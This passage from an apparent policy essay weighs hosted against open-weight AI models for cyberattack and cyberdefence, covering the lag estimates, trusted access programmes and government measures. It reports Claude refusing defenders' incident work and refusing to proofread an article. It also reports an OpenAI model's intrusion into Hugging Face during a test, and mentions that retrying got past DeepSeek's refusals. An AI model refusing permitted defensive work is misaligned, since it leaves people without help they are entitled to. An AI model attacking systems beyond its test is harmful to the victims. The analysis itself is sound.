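OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, after the investigators had found their own solution. This should help in the next incident, but it would not have unblocked Claude. Other companies will have the same trouble unless they enrol in advance. Even Anthropic's two-day target is slow compared with September's credential theft, which took less than six hours. Companies that don't expect an attack are probably the least likely to have applied.

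Hugging Face's experience wasn't unusual. Axios reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Filters might work better if they gave more weight to what the user wants done with an attack command. Putting old commands in order is much less dangerous than writing new ones, though an attacker could also ask for an "analysis" to learn a technique.

### How far open-weight models trail

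Restrictions on hosted models matter less if an attacker can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure, 4 months, came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure came from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 performed at the level of the older Opus 4.5. AISI regarded the networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it hadn't tuned its set-up to improve their performance.

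Later estimates are similar. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security than AISI's early ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi's files in November, about five months later. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

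A gap of five months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, worked with AISI in July to test an earlier Kimi model, K3, on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. With their safeguards off, the best hosted models built exploits that let an attacker run any code for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 built no such exploits. An attacker forced by safeguards to use Kimi K3 instead of the best hosted models would have been much less able to exploit these flaws.

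A lower price partly makes up for lower ability. At advertised prices, a full-length run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it can't do a necessary step at all.

### The cases for restriction and for openness

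People who favour restriction stress that an open-weight release can't be undone. A developer can improve a failing filter on a hosted model or withdraw the model, but has no such control over files that people have downloaded. Attackers may not need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused a few tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

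Keeping models hosted also makes attackers easier to catch. Anthropic, for example, caught those behind the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025. But they had taken data from victims before Anthropic stopped them, so hosted safeguards had at best slowed them down.

The opposing case is that restrictions mostly burden people who obey them. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) complains that Claude Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread the article, while Chinese open-weight models seemed to have no such restrictions. Willison thinks rules meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. Delangue, of Hugging Face, also wants defenders to have much more computing power, and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports a call for $100 million worth of it to build cyberdefences.

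Open-weight models also let defenders keep sensitive data in-house and adapt the model to their own systems, and nobody can cut off their access during an incident. AISI worries about the risks of open release, but it also lists these benefits and uses open-weight models in some of its own safety research.

Both sides have commercial interests in this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted models, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open ones.

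The Hugging Face investigation, often cited in favour of openness, supports only part of that case. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best hosted models but still good enough to reconstruct the attack, so investigators may need an open-weight model but not the most capable one. The best model does matter for finding flaws before attackers do, because a defender with a weaker model may miss what an attacker's model finds. Trusted access can give defenders the best model without releasing its weights to everyone.

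Restrictions by one developer also achieve little if another releases an equally capable model. Stricter rules for hosted models from American companies wouldn't affect the leading open-weight models in these tests, which all come from Chinese companies. A new open-weight model helps attackers most when it is clearly better than anything they can already download.

In October, a run of critical vulnerabilities came to light in widely used software such as GitLab, and some people called it "Black October". It led Lambert (2026) to reconsider the risk from open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also thought that the strain on incident responders looked like "the system working", since more people were trying to repair the internet. A burst of disclosures is weak evidence for either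 side of the dispute, because it doesn't show whether open-weight models, hosted models or people found the flaws.

### What a delay is worth

A middle position is that attackers will eventually get these abilities, but defenders can use the time before then to prepare. AISI calls the gap between hosted and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders, which is similar to OpenAI's "defender's window".

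But defenders don't all get the whole five months, because most of them have to wait for access too:

time to prepare = lag of open-weight models − wait for access

Anthropic had Mythos 5 in June. In August, about three months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's files came out, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that companies on its Enterprise plan could use the model to scan their code. Anthropic first let verified individuals use a Mythos model with fewer restrictions in October, about one month before the Kimi release. They got the newer Mythos 5.1, which may still have been better than Kimi, but they had little time to use it before Kimi was available.

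Organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch, according to Healey, while even seven months, the top of AISI's range, is only about 213 days. A typical organisation would therefore still be exposed when the delay ended, even if the patch had been ready on the first day. The delay helps a browser maker much more, if it can update its users within days.

OpenAI, for example, used the time well. CyberScoop reports that before the limited release of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI used GPT-6 to find at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and to write exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux. The software's maintainers had patched all of them by the time of the announcement, although not everyone who runs Linux will have installed the patches. By comparison, 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported have known patches.

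If open-weight models stay five months behind the leading models, attackers who depend on them will always be searching software that defenders have had a chance to check with a better model. Defenders would keep this advantage as long as the gap lasted and they kept up with repairs. The advantage would be smaller against a state that could build a leading model of its own.

### What governments have done

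US policy has so far encouraged the use of agents in cyberspace more than it has restricted it. In the Cyber Strategy for America, released on 6 March 2026, the White House promises to adopt and promote agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The word "disruption" suggests that the government wants to use them to attack its opponents' operations as well as to protect its own networks.

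*When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the researchers who described highly autonomous cyber-capable agents that month, treats delaying the spread of such agents to malicious users as one layer of defence, alongside reducing weaknesses, detecting attacks and disrupting them. It says a complete ban is unlikely to work because states have too much to gain. Instead, it recommends that senior officials authorise high-risk operations and that states promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems. It also recommends keeping detailed tests of hacking ability private, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and make it more dangerous.

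In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill for emergencies, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. They cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control.

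The reporting rule covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report the incident the sponsors cited. A shutdown order would work on a hosted model, but a developer can't switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity* reports that in February NIST launched an initiative on how agents prove their identity to the systems they use. In May, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on adopting agents securely, which warned about connecting them to sensitive infrastructure. Attackers have no reason to follow such standards, but identity standards could still help a company notice an intruder, because an agent without a valid identity would stand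 out once all the legitimate ones had one.

Governments can also limit access directly. Willison mentions a US ban on Claude Fable in June and blames the threat of export controls for some of the restrictions that frustrate defenders. Such a ban immediately takes a model away from honest customers, while attackers can switch to an open-weight model the same day.

### Measuring the delay and its use

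Testers could measure the delay by running every major open-weight model on the same tests as the hosted ones within days of its release. They should report the lag separately for finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through a network, because a model may catch up in one before the others. They should also publish the date when ordinary vetted defenders got each hosted model, because a six-month lag would be much less useful if most defenders waited five months for access.

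A different test could measure how well defenders used the time. Suppose a hosted model found 1,000 flaws in a set of programs in June, and an open-weight model came out in November. Testers would use the open-weight model to search the June versions of the same programs. If it found 600 of the same flaws, and nearly every affected machine already had patches for 450 of them, defenders would have been protected against three quarters of the flaws both models could find. Testers would then compare this with similar programs that nobody had searched with the hosted model, to see how many of the patches would have arrived anyway. If the share of flaws patched was the same in both groups, early access would have achieved very little.

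Investigators of real attacks could check whether restrictions hold attackers back by recording which model an attacker used, when they can identify it, and whether the attacker had tried a hosted model first. If most attackers had given up on hosted models and settled for weaker ones, the safeguards would be working. The case for restriction would be much weaker if attackers still got what they wanted from hosted models, or if attacks didn't increase when better open-weight models came out.

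The easiest effect of access limits to measure is the delay they cause defenders. AI companies could give experienced investigators the records of a staged intrusion and randomly assign them a hosted model with normal safeguards, the same model with trusted access, or an open-weight model on their own computers. Comparing how long each group took to find the stolen credentials would show how much refusals delay defenders during an attack, and whether trusted access removes that delay or defenders still need a model of their own.
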